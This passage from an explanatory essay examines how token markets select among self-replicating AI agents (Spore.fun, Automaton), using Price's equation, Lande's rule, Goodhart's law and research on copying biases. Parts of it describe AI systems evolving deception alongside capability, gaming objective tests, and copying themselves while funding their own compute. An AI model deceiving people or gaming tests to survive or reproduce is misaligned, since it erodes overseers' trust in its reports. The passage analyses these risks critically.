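Adam and Eve had identical code. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" (traits suggested by people) to their offspring, Adam's account posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its line, while Eve's welcomed the idea. Tong used this disagreement to set different rules for each line. Adam's descendants would launch on Pump.fun with no protection against snipers, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly even if many died. Eve's would accept proposals from people, limit how much each buyer could put in, and set aside fixed shares of their money for trading, running costs and payments to the parent.

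Hu and Rong present this as a form of cultural speciation, produced by two weeks of different experience. They explain the posts more modestly, as outputs of a language model that drew on two different memory logs and was also affected by its own randomness and the wording of the prompts.

Randomness alone might explain the difference. A language model that answers the same question twice can give opposite answers, particularly on a matter of taste. To show that experience made the difference, the developers would have had to ask each agent the question many times, and do the same with copies whose memories had been wiped. Adam and Eve had also probably been running for less than a week rather than two, because the identification number that X gave Tong's memo on the split dates it to 31 December 2024.

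The split does show how a passing remark can become heritable. Adam's post affected Adam's descendants only because Tong wrote it into their launch rules. The two sets of rules could have served as a natural experiment on whether open or protected launches lead to more offspring, but Hu and Rong report births by generation, not by family line.

### What the record can show about traits

Between four and eight of the fourteen agents became parents, depending on how the births were shared out. With so few parents, a setting can easily appear to matter by chance. Suppose ten settings vary independently, each divides the agents into two groups of seven, and four agents become parents purely by luck. For any one setting, the chance that all four parents come from the same group is 7%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 52%, even though none of them affected who became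 a parent. The problem is worse with real families, because relatives share settings that neither helped nor harmed them.

Spore.fun also ran only once and had no control group. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran each condition ten times, including one in which they removed agents at random. A comparable control for Spore.fun would have let some agents, chosen by lottery, reproduce regardless of their token's price. If their descendants had ended up with the same settings as the winners' descendants, selection by price would have had no effect on those settings.

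The agents shared a language model, which limited what selection could achieve, but a mutation in a Spore.fun prompt could still have changed an agent's behavior a great deal. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of their agents' prompt to the first. The share of reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%, although the model and the sentence were unchanged. It is unknown whether any mutation in Spore.fun changed a token's price.

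Passing on altered weights would put the model itself under selection, but it would not obviously work better. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that perfect copies of the weights give evolution no variation to act on. When the researchers let weights mutate as they passed from parent to child, the family lines broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled.

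The Spore.fun experiment shows that software can turn a token price into births and deaths of agents, and that the price can respond before an agent has done anything. It also gives some reason to think that belonging to a famous family helped agents more than any inherited setting. It cannot show that the market favored persuasion or competence, because nobody measured either across successive generations.

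Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch that could end any agent at will, and X could suspend an agent's account. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) therefore overstates the agents' independence when it cites Spore.fun as evidence that language model agents already operate with "no human able to reach in and stop them".

### Later agents that must pay their way

Later projects have mostly kept the requirement that agents cover their running costs but dropped the requirement to issue a token. The best-known is probably Automaton, an open-source agent that Sigil Wen released in early 2026. It holds a crypto wallet, pays for its own computing and can copy itself. Wen describes the rule this way: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands of these agents were running by February, trying to earn money from prediction markets and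 online software, and that they drained $1,000 server credits within minutes. This shows that the agents spent money, but not that they earned any. COAI, a critic of the project, says it had no outside evaluation or behavioral benchmarks, so even if some agents outlasted others, there would be little data on why.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition that a self-funding agent has to meet:

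E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Revenue counts the same whether it comes from token buyers, customers or victims of fraud, but each source would favor a different sort of agent.

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could meet this condition for long by working. They cited the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects. The best agent at the time had succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index does not subtract the cost of running the model, so it doesn't show that such work would be profitable, but paid work is now a much more plausible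 alternative to selling tokens.

Agents left to find their own customers have earned very little. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with long-running agents, none of them made money outside assigned tasks until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of one agent's essays.

DX Terminal Pro, the trading event that Barton and colleagues studied, resembled Spore.fun's market more closely. For 21 days, 3,505 agents running the same model traded twelve memecoins with their users' money. DXRG, the company that ran the event, advertised "blockchain Darwinism", but the rules eliminated weak tokens rather than weak agents. The agents did not reproduce. Because users supplied the capital, an agent that traded badly could continue for as long as its user allowed.

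The clearest result on an inherited trait comes from a system without language models. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built servers that share media files, rent their own hardware with bitcoin and buy new servers as offspring. They tested the code on replicas of the real payment network and server market. Each server had a caution value, c, between 0.35 and 0.9. After reproducing, a parent had to keep enough money for about 60 × (1 + c) days of rent, or 81 days for the least cautious servers and 114 for the most cautious. A child inherited its parent's caution value with a small random change and a shift back towards 0.5.

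With simulated income, the system recorded 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 days. Servers with low caution reproduced faster when income was high. Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected cautious servers to survive better when income paused, but the cautious servers did not, so selection favored low caution overall. The income did not depend on attracting an audience, so the result is not evidence about persuasion or hype. It suggests that when money buys copies, selection may favor agents that spend it on copies early, regardless of their other abilities.

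Language models running simulated online shops in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) faced a similar trade-off. Large cash reserves helped shops survive but limited their growth. Ten of 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, two of them on day 17, before the shops had received any sales revenue. Spore.fun's deadline would have rewarded the risky shops that happened to grow in time, because success depended on reaching a high valuation, regardless of how close an agent had come to ruin.

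*Economy of Minds* (2026) uses nearly the same breeding rule as Spore.fun, but its agents get their money from a different source. They cooperate on tasks, and those whose work contributes to a solution gain wealth, survive longer and are more likely to become parents of new, mutated agents. In one run, the agents that carried out plans and wrote final answers had many descendants, while those that planned or searched the literature had few.

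## How does selection change traits that nobody priced?

Hardly anyone who buys an agent's token is paying for competence itself. Competence can still rise or fall as people copy the agents with expensive tokens, because they copy an agent's traits together. A developer who copies a prompt for its jokes also copies its effect on the agent's arithmetic. Biologists worked out the mathematics of such side effects for animals and plants, and it applies to agents too because it requires only parents, offspring and a trait to measure.

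### Selection and transmission

The most general statement is an equation from George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in essentially this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the value of a trait in one parent, such as an agent's number of promotional posts per day, and Δz̄ is the change in the average from one generation to the next. A parent's fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. The first term on the right, called selection, is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term, E(wΔz), called transmission, is the average difference between a parent and its own offspring, Δz, weighted by fitness. It covers every change that happens during copying.

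Suppose four agents post 2, 4, 6 and 8 promotions a day, an average of 5. The first two leave no copies, the third leaves one and the fourth leaves three. Perfect copies would average 7.5 promotions a day, so selection adds 2.5. If copying also makes each copy post one fewer promotion a day, transmission subtracts 1, and the new average is 6.5.

Gardner emphasizes that the equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. Some critics have compared it to telling a football team to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that a child who is new to football needs to know that. For token-linked agents, the equation is useful because it separates two causes of change that are easy to confuse.

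The covariance doesn't separate merit from luck, though. In the example it is 2.5 whether the fourth agent's posts persuaded people to buy its token or a billionaire happened to see them. To remove luck, Gardner replaces the number of offspring each parent left with the number expected beforehand, averaged over everything that might have happened. Estimating that average takes many similar agents or many repeated runs, and Spore.fun had neither.

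When a language model does the copying, its own biases enter every prompt it rewrites. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), researchers passed texts along chains of models that each rewrote what they received. Small biases built up and drew the texts towards particular end states, more strongly for toxicity than for length, even though nobody was selecting among the texts. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* raises the same problem for people, since laboratory experiments can produce much of culture's order without selection. If token-linked agents grow more excitable from one generation to the next, the market may therefore have played no part in the change.

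### How chance slows the response

Livestock breeders use a simpler equation, which Rogers (2023) explains in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on. The response, R, is the change in the next generation's average.

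Some causes of an agent's success have a heritability near zero. The operator's capital, for example, might have the largest selection differential and still produce almost no response among imitators, because they don't inherit it.

Chance reduces S, the difference between the chosen parents and the average agent. Suppose a platform copies the agents whose token prices are in the top 1%, roughly as selective as graduation on Pump.fun, and that persuasiveness and price both follow bell curves. If price depended on persuasiveness alone, the parents would be 2.67 standard deviations more persuasive than average. If the correlation between the two is only 0.1, most of the places go to agents that were lucky or well funded, and the parents are 0.27 standard deviations above average. With a heritability of one half, the response falls from 1.33 standard deviations per generation to 0.13. *Linking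 quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives a version of the equation with a separate factor for accuracy, meaning how well the measured trait reveals the inherited one. Token prices probably have very low accuracy for most of an agent's traits.

A response that small is also hard to detect. Spore.fun had at most eight parents, and the average of eight agents drawn at random typically differs from the population average by 0.35 standard deviations, more than the 0.27 that selection contributes here. A breeder would need about 55 parents for a shift of 0.27 to be twice as large as its random error.

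The breeder's equation can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both the trait and the price. *The 'algebra of evolution'* warns that the equation describes change accurately only if the trait itself causes the differences in fitness, an assumption that is more reasonable on a farm than in the wild. Suppose rich operators buy more of their own agents' tokens and also pay for more posts. Agents that post a lot will then have higher token prices, but someone who copies their prompts without the same budget won't get more posts or a higher price.

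### Two traits at once

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, set out a way to handle several traits together. The response follows what is often called Lande's rule:

Δz = Gβ

Δz is now a list of changes, one for each trait. β lists the traits' selection gradients, each measured with the other traits held fixed. G is a table of inherited variation, with the variance of each trait on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. A covariance is positive when two traits tend to be inherited together and negative when more of one tends to come with less of the other.

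Take two traits, promotion (how hard and how well an agent pushes its token) and competence, each with an inherited variance of 1. Let the gradient for promotion be 0.5 and the gradient for competence 0.05, so that the market favors both but promotion ten times as strongly. If the covariance is c, the rule gives:

change in promotion = 0.5 + 0.05c

change in competence = 0.05 + 0.5c

| Inherited covariance (c) | Change in promotion | Change in competence |
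|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.52 | +0.25 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| −0.1 | +0.495 | 0 |
| −0.4 | +0.48 | −0.15 |

The changes are in standard deviations per generation. Promotion rises by about half a standard deviation in every row, so the covariance barely affects it, but the change in competence depends almost entirely on the covariance. In the first row, four fifths of the gain in competence is a correlated response to selection on promotion. In the last row, competence falls even though buyers slightly prefer competent agents. Competence does not change when the covariance is −0.1, because its selection gradient is a tenth of promotion's. If it were a fiftieth, a covariance of −0.02 would cancel the buyers' preference for competence.

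In animals, selection on one trait can also change other traits correlated with it. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) describes 94 bugs that researchers collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the dead bugs, though the difference could have been chance. But among bugs that were alike in their other measurements, a larger thorax clearly improved the odds of survival. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, which were a serious disadvantage. Holsinger also describes garter snakes in California, whose inland and coastal populations differ in their number of tail vertebrae. Stevan Arnold estimated that about half of that difference came from selection on body vertebrae.

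Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors, a case that resembles the table's second row. Capability and deception each add to a system's fitness and are inherited independently, so neither helps or hinders the other. If fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of leaving exact copies, both traits rise to the highest levels the systems can reach. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests rather than human judgment. Systems might still game the tests, but deceiving people would no longer help them reproduce. A token price is very different from such a test because it consists largely of people's guesses about other people's guesses.

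Whether a token market favors persuasion or competence depends on how the two covary in real agents, which nobody has measured for agents with tokens. The covariance could be positive or negative. A stronger language model is probably better at both writing promotions and doing tasks, which would make the covariance positive among agents that run on different models. Among agents on the same model, as in Spore.fun, that source of covariance disappears, and what remains may be mostly trade-offs, because an agent that uses its computing budget on posts has less left for checking its work. Experiments that train models to win an audience's approval are also relevant to this question.

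The covariance can also change quickly. Arnold's snake calculation assumed that G stayed constant over many generations, which Holsinger lists as a weakness. The assumption is much worse for agents, because an operator who switches models may change every entry in G in an afternoon.

### A market in arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues have shown most clearly that a market can change an unpriced trait in language model agents. Each of their runs had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning off, and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

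Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the brevity market, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (word fragment) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers randomly picked a parent from the five most profitable survivors and had the same language model rewrite its prompt "with variation". Nobody told the agents, or the model that rewrote the prompts, how the payments worked. The agents got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming.

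Under these rules, an agent in the accuracy market breaks even if 80% of its answers are right. The agents began at 37%. At that accuracy, an average agent loses about 215 units a round, enough to ruin it within five rounds. In the brevity market, an agent breaks even at 100 fragments per answer, and the agents began at about 309.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with mutated copies of randomly chosen parents. This condition has copying but no selection, so any steady trend should come from how the model rewrites prompts. It therefore estimates the transmission term in Price's equation. They ran each condition ten times.

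| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Fragments per answer | Founding family lines left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Brevity market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The brevity market made the agents much worse at arithmetic, although it put no price on arithmetic, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82, and it was nearly as strong within each condition. The charge put a negative selection gradient on length and accuracy had no gradient of its own, but the covariance between them was strongly positive, so under Lande's rule accuracy fell along with length. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every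 agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

The rewriting may have caused part of the rise in the accuracy market, because there was also a rise in the neutral condition, to 67%. That rise was about half as large, though with only ten runs it is not statistically significant. The rewriting probably accounts for less than half of the accuracy market's rise, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral condition, so the rewriting had fewer chances to act. The accuracy market still ended significantly above the neutral condition in accuracy, but not in length. In the brevity market, selection worked against the drift from rewriting, and accuracy finished 57 points below the neutral level.

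The experiment used one model and one kind of problem. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that written working improves it, and they tuned some settings in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or communicate, and they had no audience, so the experiment didn't directly test persuasion or hype. Selection was also much more accurate than it could be in a token market, because each agent's balance depended on its own answers, while a token's price depends heavily on snipers, luck and the operator's money. Similar side effects could occur among token-linked agents, but probably more slowly and erratically.

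### Worse science without cheating

Charging for length is at least an obvious threat to quality. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath studied a reward that sounds harmless, the number of papers a laboratory publishes. They simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and can publish a new result only if it is positive. Laboratories differ in effort, e, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. The share of false hypotheses that a laboratory wrongly confirms is:

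α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

W is the laboratory's power, the chance that it confirms a true hypothesis. At each step, an old laboratory closes, and a new one inherits, with small random changes, the methods of a laboratory that has many successful publications.

The laboratories began with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. By the model's formulas, such a laboratory publishes about 0.08 new findings per step, and 36% of them are false. A laboratory with the same power but the minimum effort has a false positive rate of 67%. It publishes about 0.68 findings per step, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false. When effort could evolve, it fell and false findings increased. No laboratory planned this change, which happened because laboratories that put in less effort published more and left more successors.

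Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories check one another's results. A laboratory whose finding failed a check lost 100 times the payoff it had gained from that finding. Effort declined more slowly but still ended near its minimum, even when half of all studies were checks, because some careless laboratories always escaped detection and outproduced the careful ones.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error. In the original program, a laboratory's tendency to check others' work could mutate but had no effect. With the error fixed, checking at first spread to nearly every study because checks were easy to publish, then declined once careless original research was rewarded more. Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath's 2023 correction did not change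 their conclusions.

For a token-linked agent, a post that excites buyers corresponds to a positive result, and checking whether the post is true corresponds to effort. Checking takes time and sometimes shows that an exciting claim is false. If buyers can't see how much checking an agent does, developers who honestly copy "what works" may copy the agents that check least. The comparison probably makes token markets look better than they are, because a memecoin that graduates in four minutes leaves no time to check a claim, and no one has to pay back the gains if the claim was false.

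Another possible remedy in the model is to give negative results more credit. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, a 2019 follow-up, examines how much credit they would need. If negative results counted as much as positive ones, the careless laboratory's advantage in output would shrink from nearly nine times to 1.6 times, the advantage it gets from speed alone. Buyers have no similar reason to reward an agent for saying that it has no news.

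### Goodhart's law

Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies to a token's price once somebody uses the price to measure something else, as Tong did in assuming that a profitable agent must have good strategies.

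*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four can affect token prices:

- Regressional: the measure is only partly correlated with the goal, so the highest scores include a lot of luck. An agent with a top price is probably less impressive than the price suggests.
- Extremal: the correlation holds for ordinary scores but fails at the extremes. Many of the memecoins nominally worth over $1 billion in Mongardini and Mei's data had almost no money in their pools.
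- Causal: raising the measure does nothing for the goal. An operator who buys the agent's token makes it more expensive without making the agent any better.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as snipers did in Spore.fun.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show mathematically that the damage from selecting on a measure depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is now the true goal and ξ is the error. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the measure becomes less informative among the top scores, but too slowly to matter much. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the correlation between the measure and the goal becomes negative among the top scores. Choosing the highest scorer is then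 worse than choosing a fairly high one.

They also give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have such thick tails. If the measure and the goal correlate at 0.99, one shouldn't select fewer than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Token markets are about that selective, and no one would suggest that price tracks any trait of an agent that closely. The errors in token prices seem likely to have thick tails, since a $54 purchase can multiply a coin's price. If they do, the most expensive agents may be a worse guide to quality than the moderately successful ones.

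Most of these results assume that the measure's error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption, which probably doesn't hold in token markets, because an operator whose agent can do nothing useful has more reason to fake demand for its token. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider an extreme case where the worst candidates have the most erratic scores. Selecting hard enough on the measure then selects the worst candidates, with no limit to how bad they can be.

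### Does hype wear out?

So far the gradients have been fixed numbers, but hype may pay less as more agents use it. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a trait's fitness depends on how common the trait is. The standard model is replicator dynamics, which *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* names as a close mathematical relative of Price's equation. If x is the share of agents that hype their tokens, then:

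rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(fitness of hyping agents − fitness of quiet agents)

Hype spreads among agents as long as it pays better than staying quiet, and stops spreading when the two pay the same. The payoffs could converge because agents have to share the same buyers when many of them hype their coins, or because buyers who have lost money on hyped coins become harder to excite.

A steady supply of new buyers might keep hype profitable. It can't remove crowding, because each extra hyping agent still takes attention from the others, although a larger crowd of buyers can support more of them. Its effect on learning is easier to see with a small model. Suppose that each week newcomers replace a share r of all buyers, and that an inexperienced buyer learns to ignore hype with probability Lx, so that learning is faster when hype is common. The share of buyers who are still inexperienced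 settles at:

u = r / (r + Lx)

Now suppose a hyping agent earns twice as much as a quiet one when all buyers are inexperienced, and nothing from buyers who have learned. Hype then pays better as long as u, the share of inexperienced buyers, is above one half, or equivalently as long as x, the share of agents that hype, is below r/L. With 10% of buyers new each week and L at 30%, hype spreads until a third of the agents use it. If newcomers replace at least 30% of buyers each week, hype takes over completely. It still pays less as it spreads, but it never earns less than staying quiet. The payoffs are invented, and the useful part of the model is the comparison between how fast new buyers arrive and how fast buyers learn.

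Nobody seems to have measured either speed. Mancino counted the distinct wallets that used Pump.fun each day in late 2024 and described a market of small investors seeking quick profits. But a daily count doesn't distinguish newcomers from regulars, and one person can use many wallets. Researchers could run a better test with blockchain records, measuring what share of each token's buyers had never bought on Pump.fun before and whether wallets that lose money on heavily promoted coins avoid the next ones.

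The indirect evidence on whether buyers learn is mixed. In Kamat's data, launch features associated with graduation in one fortnight did not predict it in the next. Buyers may have caught on, or the data collection may have changed. But a larger share of tokens graduated in September 2026 than a year earlier, so buyers as a group had not obviously learned to stay away.

Buyers can learn from the data on Pump.fun, which shows every coin's trades and largest holders and labels the creator's wallet, as *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* describes. But tracking sites rank wallets by number of trades as well as by returns, and a newcomer might copy a wallet because it trades often, even though frequent trading is no evidence of profit.

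Hype could also become a requirement. If nearly every token launches with a stream of excited posts, the posts no longer help it stand out, but a token without them may look abandoned. Agents would then keep promoting their tokens even though none gained an advantage from it. Selection on promotion would fade too, because agents would differ little in how much they promoted. Any competence lost by then would not return unless something else began to reward it.

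## Whom do human audiences follow and copy?

Buyers determine how much each of an agent's traits earns. Most buyers decide quickly and with little information, as do developers looking for an agent to imitate. They can't test every agent, so they rely heavily on what other people seem to have chosen or gained. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how ideas and habits spread through populations, have a theory of these shortcuts. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out much of it in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White added an account of prestige in 2001. These researchers call the shortcuts biases, meaning only tendencies to adopt some things more readily than others. A bias in this sense can be a good way to learn.

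### Four copying biases

Success bias means copying whoever gets the best results. A novice who copies the fishing crew with the biggest catches will probably learn something, because catches are easy to see and depend partly on skill. Copying works badly when results are mostly luck and there are many people to choose from. Suppose 1,000 traders have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any month. After six months, about 16 will have beaten it every month. Someone who copies one of the 16 still has an even chance of beating the market next month.

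*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulates scientists who prefer theories that look successful, without modeling prestige or status. Even so, a theory's apparent success can differ from its actual success, because scientists judge it by whatever data they have. Developers have a similar problem if they see only the agents that became famous.

A rising price chart is a particularly poor cue of success. It shows what earlier buyers have gained, but a late buyer who copies them can't get those gains because she has to pay the higher price.

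Prestige bias means copying people whom others already pay attention to. Henrich and Gil-White argued that this helps when skill is hard to judge. A beginner who can't recognize a good hunter can still see whom the experienced hunters listen to. A follower count gives roughly the same information if the followers have some knowledge and leave when the advice is bad. But people also follow accounts for other reasons. *Finfluencers on TikTok* (2026), a study of financial influencers, notes that influencers commonly use promotions and giveaways to gain followers, and that cybercriminals use similar tactics. Some followers may also be bots.

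Learners often can't tell which of a prestigious person's habits led to success, so they copy many of them. Developers do the same with a famous agent, copying its useless traits along with its useful ones.

Conformity has a narrower meaning in this theory than in everyday speech. A conformist learner is more likely to adopt the majority's choice than the size of the majority would suggest. For example, suppose that everyone asks three random people which of two options they prefer and goes with the majority. If a share p of the population prefers the first option, the share after one round is:

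p′ = 3p² − 2p³

A 60% majority grows to 65%, then 72%, then 80%, although nobody has learned anything new about the options.

Following a majority can still be sensible. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copied the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time. A token's holder count doesn't distinguish between these cases. A thousand holders could each have judged the token separately, or the rest could have copied a few early buyers.

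Content bias depends on the message rather than on who sent it or how many people believe it. People remember and repeat some kinds of material, such as threats and gossip, more readily than others. This is useful when the memorable material is also important, as a warning often is. But a writer can exploit it by making a worthless claim memorable. Content bias is the only one of these biases that can help an agent with no followers, record or buyers. Truth Terminal was in roughly that position when it began posting about its obscene religion.

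### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured how much a song's success depends on people seeing one another's choices. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

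Each world had about 700 participants and started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between worlds could come only from chance and participants' reactions to earlier choices. In a real market, researchers see only one history and can't tell whether a hit would succeed again if the market started over.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list, the format crypto tracking sites use for tokens and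 traders.

Quality still mattered somewhat. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, since they could become modest successes or huge hits.

Quality here means appeal, measured by how many people download a song without knowing what others chose. For token-linked agents, the closest equivalent is how funny or interesting strangers find an agent before it is famous. The result gives some reason to expect that very dull agents will usually fail, but no reason to expect the same of incompetent ones.

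Much of the download counts' effect was probably on which songs people tried. In the first experiment, 30% of listens led to a download in the eight worlds, compared with 29% in the independent group. In the second, the figures were 40% and 39%. On average, then, seeing the counts hardly changed how willing people were to download a song they had heard, though opposite effects on popular and unpopular songs could have cancelled out.

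Social influence is probably stronger in a token market than in Music Lab, because a memecoin buyer profits only if other people buy later. As in Keynes's beauty contest, this makes a token's popularity itself a reason to buy it, whereas Music Lab participants lost nothing by ignoring a popular song they disliked. Operators can also buy their own agents' tokens, so a dull agent with a rich operator may do better than a dull song could.

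### Small differences in appeal, large differences in income

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why slightly better performers can earn far more than their rivals. When it costs little to serve more people, as it does for a singer selling recordings but not for a tutor, a performer with a small advantage can take a much larger share of the audience. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that the steep rise in earnings in Rosen's model comes from this greater output, and doesn't require audiences to see several mediocre performers as a poor substitute for one good one.

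A simplified version gives a sense of the sizes involved. Let q be a performer's appeal and m the number of customers, each of whom pays q. Suppose that adding one more customer costs m^ε, where a small ε means that the cost hardly rises as the audience grows. The performer adds customers until the next one would cost as much as she pays, which happens when m = q^(1/ε). Income is q times m, so:

income = q^(1 + 1/ε)

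A performer with 10% more appeal earns 21% more if ε is 1, and 185% more if ε is 0.1. Online agents are closer to the second case, because a post takes about the same effort to write whether ten people read it or a million do.

Rosen assumed that stars are more talented. The economist Moshe Adler disagreed, and reviews the dispute in *Stardom and Talent* (2005). In Adler's theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with others who know it too. An artist who gets ahead by luck then becomes more enjoyable to follow, so one of several equally talented artists can become a star. Music Lab partly supports Adler's view. The same song could succeed in one world and not in another, though the best songs had an advantage.

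For developers, this means that agents differ much more in income than in appeal. With ε at 0.1, an agent that earns ten times as much as a rival needs to be only 23% more appealing, and if Adler is right, it may be no more appealing than the rival.

### Do followers find skilled advisers?

In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) tested whether people follow the advisers who give the best financial advice. They studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for discussing stocks. The posts date from July 2013 to January 2017, according to LeCompte's *Stocktwits Tweeters as Investing Experts*.

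For each day on which somebody was positive or negative about a stock, the researchers calculated the stock's abnormal return over the next 20 trading days, meaning its return beyond what general market movements would predict. They reversed the sign for negative posts, so that correctly predicting a fall counted as a success. The average person scored −0.67% a month. Individual scores were very noisy, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many people had real skill and how many had merely been lucky or unlucky:

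| Group | Share of people | Monthly abnormal return from following their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | up to 2.6% |
| Unskilled | 17% | 0 |
| "Antiskilled" | 55% | −2.3% |

The skilled people had fewer followers than the others. The researchers counted followers in February 2018, about a year after the last posts in the sample, so the audience had time to notice who was usually right. Follower counts were very unequal, with a median of 10 and a mean of 1,037.

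Skill was hard for followers to detect. Even with all the data, fewer than 3% of people were unambiguously skilled. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that followers could have used visible behavior to find better advisers, because people who posted less, and less positively, were more likely to be skilled. But these cues were weak. According to the paper, a tenfold increase in posting lowered the probability of being skilled by 3.3 percentage points. The true figure may be 7.7 points if the regression used natural logarithms, as the paper's chart of the same relationship does. Someone whose opinions were all positive was about 3 points less likely to be skilled than someone whose opinions were half negative.

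Followers were probably looking for something other than skill, but the study doesn't show that they disliked it. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope*, which summarizes the research, concludes that popularity depended most on "frequent, entertaining engagement". Kakhbod and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper reaches the same conclusions about skill and popularity.

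Screening contributors may raise the share who are skilled. Kakhbod and colleagues cite research that found skill in 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, which curates its contributors, and in about 94% of professional analysts. They also cite a study in which StockTwits users did better than Seeking Alpha's, so the comparison isn't settled. Pump.fun is much more like StockTwits in its lack of screening, since anyone can launch a token.

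The main evidence for crypto comes from *The Crypto-influencers* (Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024). It examined about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent influencers, covering more than 1,600 crypto assets over the two years to December 2022. Prices tended to rise at first and then fall. The Evidence-Based Investor's *What happens when you follow Kim Kardashian's crypto advice?* reports an average first-day return of 1.83% and significant losses over longer periods. The early rise was larger for smaller coins and for influencers who called themselves experts.

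The tweets may not have caused the rise, because influencers may choose coins that are already in the news. Whatever the cause, the later losses mean that a follower who bought and held did badly on average. One of the researchers draws the same conclusion in ProMarket's *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023).

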